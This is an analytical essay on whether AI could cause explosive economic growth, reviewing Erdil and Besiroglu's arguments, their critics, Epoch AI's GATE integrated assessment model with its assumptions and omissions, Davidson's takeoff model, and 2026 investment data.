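Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that limits on AI training would last. Besiroglu estimated that training costs fall by roughly 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000 in ten years, and enforcing limits would then require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. A single large country could also undo the effect of restrictions elsewhere. If a country with a fifth of world output grew by 50 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, gross world product would grow by more than 30 percent in the sixth year.

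Their historical example is less convincing. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers in the late 18th century, and smugglers defeated the bans. But those laws tried to keep a technology from foreigners, whereas rules about who may practise medicine or approve a building apply at home, where governments routinely enforce them. Such rules would probably not stop AI development, but they could reserve a considerable share of tasks for humans.

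Unreliable AI would have a similar effect. If AI systems invent facts or pursue the wrong goals, companies may not trust them to work unsupervised, and human supervisors would then become the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes a human share of 25 percent more plausible. They accept that such a share, combined with an elasticity of about a third, could well prevent explosive growth, though they still consider that outcome unlikely.

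### Which economists dispute the claim itself

Some well-known low forecasts concern a different kind of AI. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates AI's effects over about a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts his forecast for US output at a gain of less than 2 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

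The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) likewise puts the gain in output at 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. These estimates could all be right about the AI available when they were made without contradicting Erdil and Besiroglu, whose claim is about AI that can replace human labour in general.

Clancy and Hammond do dispute that claim. Even assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Clancy gives explosive growth only a 10 to 20 percent chance. He distrusts growth models when they are applied so far outside the conditions they were built to explain, and notes that American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year despite electricity and computers. Besiroglu replies that neither technology could replace human labour in general. That is a reason AI might be different, but it doesn't show that the models would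 hold at ten times the usual growth rate.

Hammond's main objection is that doubling inputs will not keep doubling output. He expects the return on research to fall towards zero, and thinks technology and institutions explain rich countries' wealth better than how much labour and capital they use. If he is right about research, growth would stop accelerating, but it could still be very fast for a time, because Erdil and Besiroglu's AI-worker model reaches 30 percent without any new technology. Hammond expects a possibly dramatic but temporary rise in growth, and struggles to imagine a sustained 30 percent.

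Dietrich Vollrath was blunter. He answered no in the subtitle of his July 2023 essay on *Economic Growth Blog*, "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?" He knew the opposing case, since Coefficient Giving lists him among the economists who commented on Davidson's 2021 report.

Wachter and Wachter estimate long-run growth at about 7 percent a year, with a large risk around that figure. In a 2023 survey of economists that Clancy and Besiroglu cite, 20 percent thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61 percent were uncertain.

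American data show no acceleration so far. Josh Bivens reports in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that output grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, and by 2.2 percent over the following year. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled to 1.4 percent of US output by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. This spending counts as demand while companies are building, whether or not AI later raises productivity. The figures are evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but they don't show whether AI that does not yet exist could cause it.

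### Combining the objections

The nine objections could together make a strong case against explosive growth, even though each is fairly weak. Suppose that each "unlikely" objection has a 20 percent chance of blocking explosive growth and each "very unlikely" one has a 5 percent chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of the nine would block it would be only about 27 percent.

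Erdil and Besiroglu argue that multiplying the probabilities in this way is a mistake, because the objections tend to succeed or fail together. Several depend on the same elasticity of substitution, and others depend on how much large numbers of capable AI systems can achieve. If these systems are very good at solving problems, they may find substitutes for scarce materials and make AI safer to use, while the potential gains give governments more reason to allow it. If five objections each have a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent when they are independent, but 20 percent when a single unknown fact decides all five.

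The arguments for explosive growth are also correlated, since all three weaken if AI workers are expensive. And obstacles can accumulate, as Clancy points out. If growth would otherwise be 60 percent a year and two obstacles each cut it by 40 percent, either one alone leaves it at 36 percent, but both together bring it below 22 percent. Assessing whether each obstacle could block explosive growth alone misses this combined effect.

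Erdil and Besiroglu's final probability is therefore a judgement, not a calculation. They conclude that, given AI that can do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They call probabilities below 20 percent unreasonably low. Clancy's estimate is 20 percent or lower, but it is for growth at ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, whereas the review requires only one year above 30 percent.

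## The GATE model, from spending on computing to economic output

In Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), the price of an AI worker and the share of tasks it can do depend on how much the world spends on computing. The 2023 review takes both as given. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, where such models link emissions and warming to the economy. Erdil started the project and Besiroglu coordinated it.

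### From money to effective compute

A simulation starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion. People consume part of it, and part goes into ordinary capital such as factories and roads. The rest pays for AI chips and for research into better chips and software.

This last part raises effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since the start of 2025. If algorithms become twice as efficient, 10^26 FLOP count as 2 × 10^26 effective FLOP. Better software improves every chip already running, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards. Ben Golub, an economist whose review of GATE was published by Epoch, knew of no earlier economic model that captured this difference.

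Research follows the same kind of equation as technology in the 2023 review. The ratio λ/φ was about 0.32 for the whole economy, but it is 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, so research yields much larger gains here in the long run. In the short run, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent, because λ is 0.14. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches its limit, which is 100,000 times the 2025 level for chips and 10,000 times for software. Epoch AI calls the software limit highly speculative and considers anything from 100 to a trillion times plausible.

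Buying many chips quickly is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. GATE includes this as an adjustment cost. On the default settings, adding as many chips in a year as the world already has costs about ten times their normal price. Expanding ordinary capital at the same rate costs one and a half times the normal price. Chips also lose 30 percent of their capacity a year through failure and obsolescence.

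### From effective compute to automated tasks

Some of the effective compute trains AI, and the rest runs it. GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to the hardest to automate, without specifying which tasks they are. The share that AI can do is

a = a₀ + (1 − a₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

Here a₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start, about 10 percent. C is the effective compute that went into training, adjusted for how long the AI can work on a task. Automation begins to spread when C reaches C₀ and is complete at C₁. The FLOP gap is the number of factors of ten between C₀ and C₁. Within that gap, each tenfold increase in C automates the same additional share of tasks.

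By default, C₁ is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10^25, or about 10^25.7, which is 10.8 factors of ten below C₁. Epoch sets the FLOP gap at 55 percent of that distance, or 5.9 factors of ten, so automation begins that far below C₁, near 10^30.6.

AI can also do harder tasks by working on them for longer, for example by making many attempts and choosing the best. In GATE, using 100 times as much computing to run the AI (called inference) can replace ten times as much computing for training. The limit is 100,000 times as much inference, which can replace about 300 times as much training.

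If developers complete a training run of 10^31 effective FLOP, the AI could do only about 7 percent of the tasks not yet automated without extra inference. With the maximum extra inference, the run counts as 10^33.5 effective FLOP, which is 2.9 orders of magnitude into the gap. AI can then do about half of the remaining tasks, bringing the total to about 55 percent of all tasks.

At 2025 chip prices and with 2025 software, running enough AI to do one person's work on the hardest newly automated task would take about $8 million worth of chips. After a training run about 300 times larger, the same work would take about $80 worth. Golub asked Epoch to give a fuller justification for assuming that larger training runs reduce this cost, because developers generally charge the most per unit of text for their largest models.

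For the hardest tasks, Epoch takes the estimate of the brain's computing power that the 2023 review used and raises it about thirtyfold. Even after training, a digital worker on these tasks would need about $1 million in 2025 chips, compared with $15,000 in the review. Cheaper chips and better software would have to make up the difference.

### From digital workers to output

On each task that AI can do, GATE adds digital workers to human ones. It then combines all the tasks into an effective workforce, W:

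W = (∫ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where xᵢ is the number of people and digital workers on task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The default for ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do are bottlenecks. Output is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and A, the level of all other technology, never changes. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land.

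In the example, AI can do 55 percent of tasks. If digital workers are so plentiful that these tasks no longer limit output, and all human workers move to the other 45 percent, W is 7.4 times as large as if people did every task. Output rises 3.7-fold while capital stays the same, and 7.4-fold once capital has grown in proportion. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

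### Who decides what to spend

An imagined social planner divides the world's output, computing and workers to maximise people's lifetime wellbeing. Wellbeing depends on consumption, and each extra dollar of consumption adds less as people get richer. The planner discounts future wellbeing by 5 percent a year. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much automation each amount of computing will bring, so it invests heavily long before AI earns anything.

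Real investors know less and keep only part of what they create. Users can switch on three add-ons to represent such problems:

- **Investor uncertainty:** The planner thinks automation might stop at some point, for example at 30 percent of tasks, and invests more cautiously until AI passes it.
- **Labour reallocation:** By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to other tasks. With this add-on they never move.
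- **Research spillovers:** Much of the benefit of research goes to other firms, so companies do less of it than would be best for society. A "wedge" lowers the return on research to imitate this.

### The results and how far to trust them

In Epoch AI's GATE results from March 2025, investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Within two decades, the simulated economy has enough effective compute to automate most tasks. This result concerns only timing, because GATE's default version assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task. Economic growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times the recent rate of 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year.

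Epoch says these outputs are not its forecasts and the model is better suited to showing general patterns than exact numbers. In the default run, 20 percent of world output immediately goes to AI, which Epoch calls unrealistic. In a June 2025 commentary for Epoch AI, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. They considered the default figure of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to prove correct.

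The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, reaching full automation even a few years sooner would be worth an enormous investment.

Potlogea and Ho were most surprised that growth took off so early. In the default run, annual growth could exceed 20 percent with only 30 percent of tasks automated, and it passed 30 percent when AI could do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They concluded that bottlenecks hold back growth less than they had thought.

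That conclusion depends heavily on how fast automation happens. With plentiful digital workers and free movement of labour, raising the automated share from 10 to 50 percent makes W about 4.5 times as large. W grows by about 35 percent a year if this takes five years, but by only about 5 percent a year if it takes 30. The simulated economy automates quickly because the planner spends a fifth or more of world output on AI. The finding about bottlenecks therefore depends partly on a level of investment that Epoch itself finds unrealistic.

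Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with all three add-ons. Growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century, and it still became explosive around full automation. This is a useful test of how much friction explosive growth can withstand, but it doesn't test whether full automation is possible. Automation always reaches 100 percent in the simulation, even though the planner in their version gives a 50 percent chance that it will stop at 30 percent of tasks.

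Potlogea and Ho set the research add-on's wedge at 10, which divides research spending by ten but slows progress by only about 28 percent, because λ is 0.14. This small slowdown may help explain why the wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty to the wedge had a larger effect, cutting initial AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent.

### What the model leaves out

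Several omissions make GATE's projected growth too fast. Digital workers in the model can do physical tasks without robots, and developers never run short of training data. The model also has no companies with the market power to restrict the supply of AI, and no rules that reserve some jobs, such as being a judge, for people.

GATE also omits a possible limit on the size of training runs. With extra inference, full automation takes a run of about 10^34 effective FLOP. Software can supply at most a factor of 10,000, so developers would need at least 10^30 actual operations, about 20,000 times the largest run at the start of the simulation. Epoch's paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. GATE's default path to full automation reaches that range.

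The largest omission that probably slows growth in GATE is technological progress outside AI. AI in the model never discovers a better battery or a new drug, because A stays fixed. Epoch left this progress out partly because it could make output infinite in finite time, as in the growth models described earlier, and the planner's problem would then be very hard to solve. Because of this omission, the default results are not simply an upper limit.

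Other simplifications could shift GATE's results in either direction. Golub was especially concerned that ρ never changes. An AI system that assists experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later, and he thought allowing for this could significantly change the results. People may also find new kinds of work, which GATE rules out by fixing the list of tasks. Golub also pointed out that AI research can harm others, for example by causing political instability, so companies might do too much of it rather than too little. The planner's preferred pace would then be too fast even if the economics were right.

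### Davidson's takeoff model

GATE takes several parts from a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 with his report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The report is about how quickly AI could go from having a noticeable effect on the economy to being able to do everything. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch wrote the model's code, ran its simulations and built an online playground for it.

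The FLOP gap and the figure of 5.2 for the returns to hardware research both come from Davidson. He estimated the returns by comparing how fast computing per dollar improved between 2006 and 2022 with how fast cumulative research spending grew. Because the two models share these assumptions, similar results from them would only weakly confirm either one.

Davidson's model and GATE differ more in how they treat investment and research. Users of Davidson's model choose how fast spending on AI grows, including a faster rate after investors recognise its potential. In GATE, the planner works out the best amount to spend. Davidson's approach can stay closer to what companies do, while GATE's can show how much investment the potential benefits might justify.

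In Davidson's model, AI also takes over research tasks, which speeds up progress in chips and software. In GATE, progress depends on the money spent on research, and AI helps only by making the economy richer. A software-only singularity therefore cannot happen in any realistic run. Software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent.

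In *Comments from Ryan*, a review that Epoch also published, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered this kind of assumption a fatal flaw. He argued that GATE in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. Its most aggressive ready-made scenario was much slower than what he considered most likely. He did think GATE was better than earlier models at showing how profits from AI could pay for more chip factories. He spent about three hours on the review and was unsure whether different settings could have met his objections.

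His description of the model is largely right. Once AI can do every task in GATE, the planner stops training it, because more capable AI would add no value. Epoch accepts that its predictions around that point are likely to be poor. How much this matters before then depends on whether AI automates research or ordinary work first.

### The playground, and an AI's attempt to rebuild it

GATE has more than 40 parameters, and its online playground lets users change them, compare the results and test policies such as a limit on the size of training runs. Greenblatt found the playground slow, and one of his simulations never finished. Epoch AI advised users to change the settings slightly if a result looked odd, because the computer sometimes failed to find the planner's best choice.

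In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the playground. He gave it the paper, the original web page, a description of the graphs and the range of each parameter. It quickly produced a working website, but the economic growth it showed was far too low and the tool for comparing scenarios was missing. Ho thought the job would take several days for a person who knew the paper. He gave AI a 10 percent chance of succeeding at the first attempt by the end of 2026, and about an even chance by late 2027.

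Epoch later expanded the exercise to 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's short descriptions of these tests do not mention GATE, so they do not show whether AI could now rebuild the playground.

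The original playground may no longer be available. It was online in February 2026, but by late November the introduction to GATE on Epoch's website covered only the paper and its documentation. Earlier that month, an older documentation page still mentioned the playground.

### GATE's assumptions in 2026

Actual investment is far below what the planner would choose. In early 2026, 1.4 percent of US output went into AI data centres and equipment. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so this was roughly 0.4 percent of world output. Including spending elsewhere, the total is probably still below 1 percent, compared with 20 percent or more in the default run.

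Even so, spending is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. In 2023, the company spent $433 million.

Potlogea and Ho took the gap between the model and reality as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI. They also accepted that investors might see problems that the model omits. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because robots, regulation and competition affect whether an investor would earn back $25 trillion.

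The adjustment costs, by contrast, look too high for the present scale of investment. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. GATE's default formula implies that this growth should push the cost of chips to more than ten times its normal level. Yet AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, much as they did when Epoch chose the model's settings. Chip costs could still rise steeply if investment grew another 50-fold.

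Training runs have grown much less than total computing capacity, at least at one leading company. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than twice the largest run at the start of GATE's simulations. But Kaplan counted actual operations, while GATE adjusts its count for improvements in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency had doubled every eight months since the start of 2025, the fastest rate Epoch considered, 10^26 operations would now count as about 8 × 10^26 in GATE.

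Even with all the extra inference GATE allows, automation begins to spread only after a training run of about 10^28 effective FLOP. On the default settings, a model trained with 8 × 10^26 could automate nothing beyond the initial 10 percent of tasks. This is hard to reconcile with AI writing most of the code at some leading labs. But coding is a small part of the world's work, and the models in Hong's test still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing to recent progress, so effective compute may have grown faster than Epoch assumed.

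The requirement for full automation is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch took 10^36.5 from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution, and it considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible. Cotra's estimate assumed 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. At GATE's default rate of software progress, five years of improvement would lower the requirement about 13-fold, to roughly 10^35.4. Epoch doesn't mention this correction in its documentation. With it, automation would begin at a training run about a third as large, but the correction is small compared with Epoch's range of eight orders of magnitude.
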